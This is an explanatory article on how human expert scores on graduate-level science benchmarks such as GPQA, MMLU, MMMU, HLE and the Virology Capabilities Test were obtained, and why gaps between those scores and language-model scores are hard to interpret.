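# Expert human scores on graduate-level science benchmarks, and what the gap to language models shows

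## What are these tests, and what does an expert score on them mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to compare test-takers. Graduate-level science benchmarks contain questions aimed at people who have a doctorate in the field or are working towards one. The usual test-takers are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers report a model's accuracy, the percentage of questions on which its answer matches the key. They often report human experts' accuracy as well, and many readers treat the difference between the two as a measure of how good AI has become at science.

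Nearly all of these questions are closed-ended, meaning each has one definite answer. Some are multiple-choice, and others are exact-match, where the test-taker must give a short answer, such as a number or a formula, without options to choose from. Marking a multiple-choice question only requires comparing letters. For exact-match questions, either a program compares the answer with the key by rule, or a second language model judges whether they agree, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction and a decimal.

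### The main benchmarks

Five question sets come up often, and the oldest is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), students collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for professional exams. The questions range from elementary school to professional level, so only some of them are graduate-level science.

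GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is smaller and much harder. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the expert score as 65%. Most model scores are for GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that passed the strictest expert check.

Despite its name, SuperGPQA comes from a different team than GPQA. It is also much broader, with 26,529 questions in 285 fields, from physics to light industry. According to *SuperGPQA* (2025), experts chose the sources, students at Chinese universities rewrote the material as multiple-choice questions with nearly ten options on average, and language models helped pick out suspicious items for experts to review.

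*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests the ability to read images as well as text. Its 11,550 questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, and most include a picture such as a circuit diagram, a chemical structure or a medical scan.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, and about three quarters of them are exact-match questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed, a practice called adversarial filtering, so those models' low scores on HLE are partly a result of how the organisers chose the questions.

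A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some open-weight models are also frontier models.

### Three numbers that pass for "human level"

A line marked "human expert" on a chart may show any of three numbers. The expert baseline is the score that recruited specialists got on the test. The expert agreement rate is the share of questions on which independent experts accept the question writer's answer. The accuracy ceiling is the highest score that correct answers can earn, given that some questions or answer keys are faulty.

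An invented test of ten chemistry questions shows how much the results from an expert, a review panel and a hypothetical flawless solver can differ. The answer key is correct for the first eight questions but has an obvious error in question 9 and a subtle one in question 10. The recruited expert takes the test alone, without seeing the key. The reviewers read each question alongside its worked solution. The flawless solver always gives the correct answer.

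| Questions | Answer key | Recruited expert | Reviewers | Flawless solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Correct | Right | Accept the key | Right |
| 7 and 8 | Correct | Wrong: outside own specialty | Accept the key | Right |
| 9 | Obvious error | Correct, but loses the mark | Reject the key | Correct, but loses the mark |
| 10 | Subtle error | Correct, but loses the mark | Accept the key | Correct, but loses the mark |
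| Result | | Baseline 60% | Agreement 90% | Ceiling 80% |

Suppose a model scores 70%. It is ten percentage points ahead of the recruited expert, but someone who took the reviewers' 90% as the human level would report that it is twenty points behind.

The agreement rate comes out highest here because following a worked solution is easier than finding one, and because reviewers can miss an error. It can also fall below the ceiling if reviewers reject a correct key, which happens with very specialised questions. The organisers of HLE describe cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the disputed answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, estimates an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, or an agreement rate of 84.6%. This figure reflects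 a consensus rather than an exam result. Auditors solved a sample of the questions, and the organisers then passed each suspected error between the auditors and the question's writer until they agreed.

A test-taker can still score above this ceiling by guessing luckily or by reproducing the answer key's mistakes. Models can reproduce those mistakes because of contamination, which means that test questions or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. *SuperGPQA* reports that, during the benchmark's construction, several leading models often gave the same wrong answers, with the same faulty working, as online exercise sites. An answer key copied from the same site would count those wrong answers as correct.

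An expert baseline also depends on who the experts were and what they could use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. GPQA's experts held PhDs or were studying for them, whereas the "experts" of Yue and colleagues were college seniors who could use their textbooks. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the widely quoted expert level of 89.8% on MMLU, partly from exam percentiles and partly by educated guess, rather than measuring it.

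### Reading an accuracy figure

The bottom of the scale is rarely zero. Chance level is the accuracy that blind guessing would earn on average, and with four options it is 25%. When GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, at the time of the benchmark's release, it was therefore only 14 points above guessing. On SuperGPQA, with its longer lists of options, chance level is about 10%. On HLE it is lower still. Multiple-choice questions there have at least five options and make up 24% of the set, so a blind guesser would collect at most about 5% overall. (Formulas exist that correct a score for guessing, but most published scores are uncorrected.)

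A benchmark also stops being informative near the top of its scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a very good model and an extremely good one will both score 100%, so the test can tell models apart only in the middle of its range. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score above that middle range. In September 2026, Vals AI, an independent evaluator, listed the three leading models on its *GPQA Diamond* page at between 94.7% and 95.5%. It no longer runs the test on new releases.

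A single percentage can also combine abilities that vary separately. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed MMLU's questions with statistical methods psychologists use on exams. The overall ranking of models followed their accuracy on non-science subjects more closely than on science and mathematics, so a high MMLU score is weaker evidence of scientific ability than it appears.

### Several attempts at one question

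Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Evaluators often let it try several times and combine the results into one score, and the method they choose can change that score by ten points or more.

Mean@4 is the average accuracy over four attempts at each question. Pass@4 is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in four attempts. Majority vote grades only the model's most frequent answer to each question. For example, a model might answer three questions four times each. If it is right three times on two of them, and on the third is right once and gives the same wrong answer three times, its mean@4 is 58% (7 of 12 attempts), its majority-vote score is 67% (2 of 3 questions), and its pass@4 is 100%.

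Real results show the same spread. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on physics questions from HLE, after physicists had removed the faulty ones. The model's mean@4 was 78.7% and its pass@4 was 91.4%.

Mean@4 is normally the fair metric for comparing models with people, because an expert gives one answer per question and mean@4 estimates what a model would score under the same rule. Pass@4 gives credit if any of the four answers is correct, even if the model couldn't have known which one. This makes it very misleading on multiple-choice questions. A blind guesser with four options gets all four attempts wrong with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so its pass@4 is about 68%, higher than the 65% that GPQA's experts scored.

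### Sampling error

Even a perfectly marked score is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that the writers could have used. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For questions marked simply right or wrong it is

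SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* the number of questions. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score makes a 95% confidence interval.

A score of 69.7% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond is 138 correct answers. At that score, *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.697 × 0.303 = 0.211. Dividing by 198 gives 0.00107, whose square root is 0.033, so the standard error is about 3.3 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 76%. At a score of 94%, *s*(1 − *s*) falls to 0.056 and the standard error to 1.7 points, so the interval runs from about 91% to 97%.

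The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For 69.7% and 94%, it is 3.7 points. The difference of 24.3 points is more than six times as large, too large to be explained by luck in the draw of questions. If both test-takers answered the same questions, Miller recommends working from the differences question by question, which usually gives a smaller error. The three leaders on the Vals AI page are separated by less than one point, or under two questions out of 198, so their order means very little. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, re-examined a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

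Larger benchmarks have smaller errors, as the next table shows for a score of 50%, where the standard error is at its largest.

| Benchmark | Questions | Chance level | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 25% | 3.6 points |
| MMMU (validation set) | 900 | 22% | 1.7 points |
| HLE | 2,500 | at most 5% | 1.0 point |
| MMLU (test set) | 14,042 | 25% | 0.4 points |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | about 10% | 0.3 points |

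Repeated attempts at each question also reduce the standard error, but only up to a point, because they average out the model's inconsistency but not the chance variation in which questions were chosen. In an example from Miller, with question difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts could cut it by more than two thirds.

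The formula also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of experts, since a different group of specialists would have scored differently on the same questions. If a few people each answer many questions, their results are also clustered, because one strong physicist raises the score on a whole batch. Miller found that similar clustering, among questions about a shared text, can make the true standard error three times the simple one. The 3.3 points calculated above are therefore best read as a minimum when the score comes from a small panel.

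### Why a model and an expert might score differently

In their audit of physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues separate three causes of a "wrong" mark. In a model error, the question and key are sound and the model's answer is incorrect. In a benchmark error, the question or key is defective, for instance because the writer left out an assumption the answer depends on. In a grader error, the question, key and answer are all sound, but the grader marks the answer wrong. One grading program they examined gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

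People who try to explain a gap between models and experts usually appeal to one of three things:

- Weak reasoning: models know many facts but fail when a problem takes several dependent steps, and so they lose marks that experts would earn.
- A faulty test: defective questions, wrong keys and poor marking turn correct answers into lost marks, so that the score understates what the test-taker can do.
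- The answer format: a list of options lets a test-taker guess or eliminate, and an exact-match question does not, so the same knowledge can earn different scores.

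## Where do GPQA's four expert scores come from?

Four figures circulate as the expert score on GPQA: 65%, 74%, 81.2% and 69.7%. Each is reasonable, but they differ in which questions they cover, which people they include and how answers were counted. Part of the confusion is that GPQA comes in three sizes. *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* (2025), a blog post about trying to reproduce GPQA scores, lists an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and the Diamond set of 198. The extended set contains every question the writers submitted, and the two smaller sets were filtered from it.

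| Figure | Who answered | Questions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's expert validators | All 546 | Share of answers that matched the writer's |
| 74% | The same validators | All 546 | Agreement with the writer, counting disagreements in which the validator admitted a mistake |
| 81.2% | The same pool of validators | Diamond, 198 | Share of answers that matched, on questions that entered the set partly because of those answers |
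| 69.7% | Most likely PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 | Diamond, 198 | Share of answers that matched the key |

### Writing and checking the questions

A team from New York University and the AI companies Cohere and Anthropic paid specialists to write GPQA's questions in their own fields. Another specialist in the same field, called an expert validator, then tried to answer each question. After one round of revision, a second expert validator tried it. If independent specialists arrive at the writer's answer, the question probably has one objectively correct answer.

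The team also had three skilled people from other fields attempt each question with unrestricted web access, to test whether searching the web was enough to answer it. These non-expert validators spent more than 35 minutes per question on average and scored 34%, nine points above chance.

Each question went through only one round of revision, so a mistake that the second expert noticed could stay in the published version. This happened with the wording of a question on quantum computing.

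Collecting the data cost about $120,000, not counting the lead author's salary. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour. The creators roughly estimate 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validations and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert ones. That makes two hours, or about $200, per question, and about $109,000 for 546 questions.

The experts seem to have worked fairly quickly, at roughly fifteen minutes per question. The non-experts, who could earn large bonuses for correct answers, took more than twice as long. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving human participants extra time, suitable tools and strong incentives, and warns that a baseline without them can be artificially low. The experts might well have scored higher than 65% if they had spent an afternoon on each question.

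More expert time would also have meant fewer faulty questions, but GPQA's creators thought it could push the cost into the high six or seven figures. Top experts are also hard to recruit, since most already have good jobs and are not looking for extra income. GPQA's "experts" are therefore people with the right training who were willing to do this work, not necessarily the leading researchers in each field.

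### From 65% to 74%

On the full collection, 65% of the expert validators' answers matched the writer's. The other 35% could mean either that the question was faulty or that the validator was. To separate the two, the creators read all of the validators' comments. In a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had said outright, or described in a way that made it clear, that the mistake was their own. The creators counted those cases as agreement:

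65% + (0.25 × 35%) = 65% + 8.75% ≈ 74%

The result is an expert agreement rate, not a score that anyone obtained. It counts an expert's wrong answer as correct if the expert admitted a careless mistake, while a model's careless mistakes still count as wrong. The expert figure to compare with a model's score on this set of questions is therefore 65%.

The correction that produced the 74% removed some of the experts' own mistakes but left the flawed questions in, so up to 26% of the questions may be faulty. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* wrongly describes the 74% as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions that they had identified as flawed. That would mean the remaining 26% were sound questions that the experts got wrong.

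The true share of faulty questions is probably lower than 26%, because some validators will have made mistakes without recognising them. Specialists in the same subfield do not all know the same things, so a validator who had never met a particular reaction or theorem might have picked the wrong option and then been unable to identify a clear mistake.

### Expert agreement as an accuracy ceiling

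GPQA's creators use the agreement rate to estimate the accuracy ceiling. An agreement rate of 74% on the full set of 546 questions means about 404 questions have an answer the experts accept and about 142 are in doubt. A model that solves all 404 scores 74%. To score higher, it has to match the answer key on some of the doubtful questions, where the key may be wrong.

A test-taker can sometimes consistently predict a question writer's mistakes, for example when the writer relied on a common misconception or made a typing error that leaves the intended meaning obvious. The creators therefore expect a model's gains beyond the ceiling to come largely from getting better at predicting these mistakes. Although this is a different skill from answering hard science questions correctly, they consider it useful because many jobs involve working out what someone meant despite an error.

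A benchmark with faulty questions can still be useful. If a quarter of the questions are bad, researchers can't use the top quarter of the scale, but comparisons below that level are still valid. This assumes, as the creators state, that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the answer key on the faulty ones. Contamination could break that assumption because it helps with both kinds of question.

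In some of the unexplained disagreements, however, the writer was right and the validator was wrong. A model that knows more than the validators will answer those questions correctly and score above 74% without predicting anyone's mistakes. The agreement rate is therefore a reasonable estimate of the ceiling for models weaker than the validators, but too low for stronger ones.

For Diamond, the creators put the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%. The upper figure applies if the selection rule is taken at face value, since experts had endorsed the answer to every question in the set. The lower figure applies if their endorsement carried no information, in which case Diamond would have the same share of faulty questions as the full collection. The true share depends on how often a validator matched a wrong answer key by accident or for a bad reason. The lead author guessed that this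 was rare but had not measured it, which would have meant bringing writers and validators together to talk through each question.

A rough calculation supports the guess, at least if validators match wrong keys only by luck. Suppose 26% of all questions have a wrong key and each validator matches those keys one time in four, as a blind guesser would. Two validators would then both match a wrong key one time in sixteen. To average 65% overall, they would have to score about 79% on the questions with correct keys, and both would be right on about 62% of those. Out of 1,000 questions, both would match the key on about 16 with wrong keys and 462 with correct keys, so only 3% to 4% of the questions where both matched the key would have a wrong one. The share would be higher if writers and validators had learned the same misconceptions, which is quite possible for people trained in the same field.

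### How selection raised the validators' score on Diamond

The highest of the four figures, 81.2%, appears in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its chart of model scores on Diamond marks this figure with a line for "expert human validators". Their answers decided which questions went into Diamond, so their score partly reflects that selection.

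A question could enter Diamond in two ways. Either both expert validators had answered it correctly, or one had answered correctly and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. (Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong.) No question on which both experts failed could enter. Let *p* be the share of Diamond's *n* questions that both experts got right. Those questions contribute two correct answers each, and the others contribute one each. The total is 2*pn* + (1 − *p*)*n*, or (1 + *p*)*n*, out of 2*n* answers. The validators' accuracy is therefore

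(1 + *p*) / 2

The validators' average score can never fall below 50%, however weak they are, because at least one of them was right on every question. At 81.2%, the share of questions both got right (*p*) is about 0.62, so both were right on roughly 124 of the 198 questions and one was wrong on the other 74.

Some descriptions of Diamond misstate its selection rule. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, for example, states that both experts had to be right. If that were the whole rule, *p* in the formula would be 1 and the validators would have scored exactly 100%.

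The value of 0.62 assumes that each question had exactly two expert validators whose answers counted equally, that the admitted slips counted as wrong, and that the 81.2% comes from the same answers the team used for selection. Some detail seems slightly off, because no whole number of correct answers out of 396 gives 81.2% (321 gives 81.1% and 322 gives 81.3%). The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

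An invented example shows how strong the selection effect can be. Pairs of experts answer 800 equally difficult, faultless questions, and each expert has a 65% chance of answering any of them correctly. On average, both are right on 338 questions, one is right on 364 and neither is right on 98. If the benchmark keeps the 338, plus the quarter of the 364 in which the expert who was wrong admits a mistake, it has 429 questions, on which the original experts gave 767 correct answers out of 858, or 89%. These questions are no easier than the ones that were dropped, so a new pair of equally good experts would score 65% on them.

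GPQA's questions vary in difficulty and quality, and the filter tends to keep the clearer ones that specialists can solve, so new experts would probably score higher on Diamond than on the full collection. But they should score lower than 81.2%, because some questions qualified for Diamond through the original validators' lucky answers, and many that those validators got wrong were excluded.

### OpenAI's panel of PhDs

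A fairer baseline needs experts whose answers played no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI recruited such a group in 2024, when it introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 was the first model to outscore experts with PhDs on the Diamond questions. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

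The announcement omits most of what a reader needs to judge the comparison. OpenAI did not say how many experts took part, how long they had, what it paid them, whether they could use the web, textbooks or a calculator, or whether each person answered only questions in their own field. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which appeared a year later, asks for most of these details, even when another organisation ran the test.

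The missing detail about fields could matter a great deal, because a physicist with a doctorate who answers organic chemistry questions is a non-expert by GPQA's definition. Suppose experts correctly answer 81% of the Diamond questions in their own specialty and a third of those outside it. If a quarter of the answers came from people working outside their specialty, the group's score would fall to 69%.

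This panel is the most likely source of the 69.7% figure, although some sources attribute it differently. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a version of the test in a collection hosted by the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls 69.7% the human expert baseline "from the paper". But GPQA's creators give 65% and 74% in their own account of the expert validation, and Stanford HAI attributes 81.2% to the validators on Diamond.

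Two clues point to OpenAI instead. Its *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) gives GPQA's expert baseline as 70%, which is 69.7% rounded. Also, o1 beat the panel with a score of 77.3%, so the panel can't have scored 81.2%.

The score of 69.7% also fits a single pass through Diamond, as one would expect if it came from OpenAI's experts. If each question counts once, 138 correct answers out of 198 make 69.7%. Neither of the larger sets can produce that score. On the main set, 312 correct answers out of 448 make 69.6% and 313 make 69.9%. On the extended set, 380 out of 546 make 69.6% and 381 make 69.8%. None of this is proof, but no other known group of experts fits as well.

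If the attribution is right, the new experts scored 11.5 points lower than the original validators on the same 198 questions. By the simple formula, that gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless the panel was very small. The selection effect would produce a drop of this kind. Poorer working conditions or questions outside the experts' specialties could also have caused it, and we can't tell how much each contributed without the missing details.

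Even so, 69.7% is the best available baseline for a model's score on Diamond, because it comes from experts who answered the Diamond questions and did not help select them. The 81.2% figure is useful as a more demanding comparison, because selection inflated it.

### Figures attached to the wrong questions

Leaderboards and model announcements often attach these scores to the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests models, states that PhD experts reach 65% on the 198 Diamond questions and skilled non-experts 34%, but the 65% is the experts' score on the full collection of 546 questions.

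The 34% non-expert score cannot come from Diamond either. A question entered Diamond only if most of its non-expert validators got it wrong. Each question had three, so at most one can have been right, and their score on Diamond cannot exceed 33.3%. It was probably well below that, because filtering lowers the non-experts' score and raises the experts'. *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* gives the non-experts 30.4% on the main set, which had been only partly filtered.

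Similar mismatches appear elsewhere:

- *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* pairs the 65% with the 448 questions of the main set. The true figure for that set should be higher, since it lies between the full collection and Diamond in how strictly the creators filtered it.
- Inspect Evals quotes 65% at the top of its documentation and 69.7% further down, with no explanation of the difference, although its test uses only Diamond.
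- OpenAI sets its 70% beside GPT-4's score from November 2023, when GPQA came out. A reader would naturally assume that the 70% dates from then too, but OpenAI's own experts took the test in 2024.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* put graduate-level experts "in the 60-80% range" on the Diamond questions, which is vague but includes most of the figures above.

The choice of baseline determines which model first surpassed human experts on Diamond. OpenAI named o1, in September 2024. Stanford HAI named a later OpenAI model, o3, which scored 87.7% at the end of that year. Both claims are correct by their own baselines, because o1's 77.3% is above OpenAI's 69.7% but below Stanford HAI's 81.2%. For current models, the choice affects only the size of the lead. The best score that Artificial Analysis lists, 96.3%, is 15 points above the original validators' score on Diamond, 27 points above the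 likely score of OpenAI's panel, and 31 points above the 65% printed on the same page.

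## How are experts measured on other science question sets?

GPQA reports the scores of specialists who were paid to answer its questions. Other science benchmarks get their expert figures in different ways, and SuperGPQA has none. The comparison also includes three specialised tests: ChemBench, on chemistry; LAB-Bench, on practical biology research; and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on problems that virologists run into in the laboratory.

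| Benchmark | Source of the expert figure | What each person answered | Expert figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Published exam results and educated guesses | Real exams, not MMLU | 89.8% |
| MMMU | 90 college seniors | 30 questions in their own subject | 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6% |
| ChemBench | Chemists, many of them the makers' colleagues | Chemistry questions, with the molecules drawn | Below the best models in every topic area |
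| LAB-Bench (ProtocolQA part) | Human experts | Multiple-choice questions about faulty lab protocols | 79% |
| VCT | Virologists | Questions in the areas they named as their own | 22.1% |
| SuperGPQA | Nobody | Nothing | None |

The scores range from 22.1% to 89.8%, mostly because some tests are much harder than others. A virologist who scores 22.1% on the VCT may well be a better scientist than a student who scores 82.6% on MMMU.

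### Exam percentiles on MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy on MMLU at 89.8%. They used 95th-percentile scores from the exams that its questions imitate where they could find them, and guessed the rest. On the US Medical Licensing Examination, for example, the 95th-percentile score is about 87%. The only people they report testing on MMLU itself were crowd workers without specialist training, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who scored 34.5%, less than ten points above chance.

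The 89.8% is therefore the estimated score of someone near the top of each exam's candidates. Later publications left out this detail. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, lists the same number as "average human expert performance". Most readers will take that to mean the score of an average expert, but the figure is an average in the sense that it was averaged over 57 subjects. By definition, 95% of the medical candidates did no better than the score used in the estimate. A model could thus overtake the typical professional well before it reached 89.8%, but nobody can say how long before, because no typical professionals took the test.

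### Students on MMMU

Yue and colleagues tested their questions on three college seniors in each of 30 subjects, who answered the 30 validation questions for their subject. The students could consult their textbooks but could not search the web. The reported scores are 76.2% for the "worst" expert, 82.6% for the "medium" one and 88.6% for the "best".

No student answered more than 30 of the 900 questions, so each of these scores has to combine at least 30 people. The most natural reading is that the "best" expert consists of the top student in each subject. If so, luck could explain nearly all of the spread between the three lines. Suppose that the three students in a subject were equally good and had an 82.6% chance of answering any question correctly. The standard error of a score on 30 questions would be

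√(0.826 × 0.174 / 30) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 points. The highest of three such scores is on average about 0.85 standard errors above the middle, and the lowest about as far below it. The best students would then average roughly 88% and the worst roughly 77%, very close to what Yue and colleagues found.

In reality, the students must have differed somewhat in ability and the questions in difficulty, so luck would explain less of the spread. But the 88.6% is probably still higher than the same top students would score on a fresh set of questions, so the middle figure of 82.6% is safer to compare with a model's score.

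### Chemists and biologists

The ChemBench developers at Friedrich Schiller University Jena recall in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that they had a growing collection of questions but no idea whether 20%, 50% or 80% would be an impressive score. They worked in a chemistry department, so they invited their colleagues to take part.

ChemBench stores molecules as SMILES strings, which represent each molecule as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. Language models read these strings directly, but most chemists think in structural drawings, and a large molecule is very hard to picture from its string. So before the colleagues started, the team built a website that drew the molecules, tracked each person's progress and kept a leaderboard.

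Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports that the models outperformed the chemists in every topic area but could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or accurately judge their own performance. The panel of colleagues was a convenience sample, meaning the researchers tested people they could easily reach. Chemists who work near one another may share specialties and gaps in knowledge, so another department could have scored quite differently.

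LAB-Bench is closer to daily research work. Its tasks include finding facts in papers, reading figures, looking up database entries and planning how to copy a piece of DNA. One part, ProtocolQA, asks how to fix an error in a laboratory protocol. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the experts' average on ProtocolQA as 79%. On BioLP-bench, a harder test of the same skill, experts averaged 38%.

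In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) note that models have passed the human level on LAB-Bench's DNA-copying tasks, but they remind readers of the caveats they attached to that human evaluation in the original paper. They made LAB-Bench multiple-choice to simplify marking. In the new version, most questions have no answer options, the protocols are longer, and the test-taker may have to find the relevant paper first. Models score 26 to 46 points lower on the new version. The 79% was measured on the old multiple-choice questions, so it should not serve as the expert baseline for the new ones.

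### Virologists on their own specialties

Questions are matched to people more carefully in the VCT than in the other tests. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that it recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. They needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six on average. The virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

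SecureBio set the expert baseline by asking virologists which areas they knew best and giving each of them questions from those areas. According to AI Frontiers, no virologist received questions they had written or reviewed, and eWeek reports that they had internet access. The virologists averaged 22.1%.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, but that is not directly comparable with the virologists' 22.1%, because each virologist saw only part of the test. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person was given. For instance, if a specialist in cell culture got 5 out of 20 questions right and o3 got 8 of the same 20, o3 would win that comparison. o3 won 94% of these comparisons.

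The advantages of this method are that every comparison uses identical questions and every opponent is a real person working in their strongest area. However, the percentage of wins does not show how large the wins were, and chance can easily decide a single comparison on a short set of questions.

SecureBio concluded that specialists did so badly in their own fields because each answer in the VCT's key is the consensus of a few virologists, which individual experts were worse than expected at identifying. The leading models were surprisingly good at this, probably because their training data contain the written advice of a great many specialists. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the key.

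A virologist may therefore lose marks for solving a problem in a way that works in their own laboratory but isn't what the reviewers would do. It is hard to tell from the scores alone how much of the missing 78% comes from this and how much from real mistakes. Expert scores are also low on some other tests. *ChemInsight* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, reports that human experts scored 36.3% on one of its two measures, still well ahead of the models it tested.

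The VCT has also changed since SecureBio described it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) refers to a version with 279 questions and uses only the 107 that don't need images. The 22.1% came from a test with 322 questions, most of which had images, so it is not the right baseline for a score on those 107. On a related test about dangerous pathogens, the same report cites 31% as a score that beats the median expert on questions tailored to each expert's field.

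### SuperGPQA has no expert baseline

In *SuperGPQA*, experts who held or were pursuing a PhD reviewed and solved suspicious questions to find and repair faulty ones. They had full access to the web and spent more than 30 minutes on each question. The paper gives no score for these experts, and such a score would have been a poor baseline because they saw the questions most likely to be defective.

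The paper reports scores only for language models. The best at the time, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, reached 61.8%, which the paper presents as evidence of a considerable gap between current models and artificial general intelligence. That gap is measured from a perfect score, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1 did better or worse than human specialists would. HLE also lacks human scores for comparison.

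### One expert made of many people

When a test covers several fields, researchers usually have specialists answer the questions in their own field and then average the results. This average may be far higher than any single person could score on the whole test, even though it looks like one expert's score.

Take a test with ten fields of equal size and one specialist in each. Every specialist scores 70% in their own field and 30% in the other nine. If they all stay within their fields, the composite score is 70%. If one of them takes the entire test, the result is

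(70% + 9 × 30%) / 10 = 34%

If a test covers *k* fields, the individual's score is 30 + 40/*k* percent, which is 43% for three fields and 31% for thirty. The composite stays at 70% for any number of fields.

Suppose a model scores 50% in every field. It scores 20 points below the composite expert and 16 points above any real person who takes the whole test. It also scores below each of the ten specialists in that specialist's own field. A reporter could truthfully describe this model as either better or worse than human experts.

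A model can also beat the composite while losing to some of the specialists. If it scores 95% in six fields and 37.5% in the other four, its average is 72%, two points above the composite. If chemistry is one of those four, a chemist would still do much better than the model in that field. This would be visible only if results were reported for each field separately.

GPQA's scores of 65% for experts and 34% for people from other fields are close to those in the example. If GPQA's three subjects were equally large, a specialist in one of them would score about 44% on the whole set. MMLU's 89.8% is more extreme, because it is the score of a person who would rank near the top of the candidates in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects.

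The problem is older than these science tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which models had reached the human score by about 2020. The human results for four of the tasks came from the separate teams that created them. For the other six, SuperGLUE's own team hired crowd workers and trained them briefly on 30 examples per task. The human score on the leaderboard combined the results from all these groups.

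A composite is still the right comparison for some purposes. A large university or hospital can send a difficult question to the person who knows most about it, and the composite estimates how well such an institution would do if every question went to the right person. For a small laboratory with one biologist, that biologist's own score across all the questions is more relevant. The VCT's matched comparisons are suited to finding out whether a specialist could learn anything from the model in their own field.

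### The average expert, the best expert and the committee

Even within one field, several experts can produce very different human scores. Suppose three chemists each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their average is 70%. If they vote and at least two have to be right, they score 78%. If a question counts as solved whenever any of them gets it right, the figure is 97%. (Real colleagues have often learned the same misconceptions, so the gain from combining their answers would be smaller.)

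The 97% is the human equivalent of pass@3, which works like pass@4 but with three attempts. Some published baselines are also of this kind, such as the 35% for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in a list of human scores compiled by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. The 35% is the share of problems solved by at least one team. The teams were made up of 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, who had four and a half hours and internet access. Comparing the 35% with a model's average over single attempts therefore favours the humans.

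*TasteVal* (2026), which tests whether AI systems make good choices in AI research, instead has at least two specialists attempt each task and uses the best result as the expert baseline. This sets a demanding standard, but it also favors lucky attempts, as MMMU's "best" line probably does. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of attempts and keep its best one.

Each of these choices is acceptable as long as readers know about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to briefly justify a human score that is neither an average nor the same measure they use for the model.

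### When unequal conditions reverse the result

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines in *Position* and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly. They assessed the baselines with a checklist based on their own recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, which draw on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation. Researchers can also use the checklist to plan new baselines.

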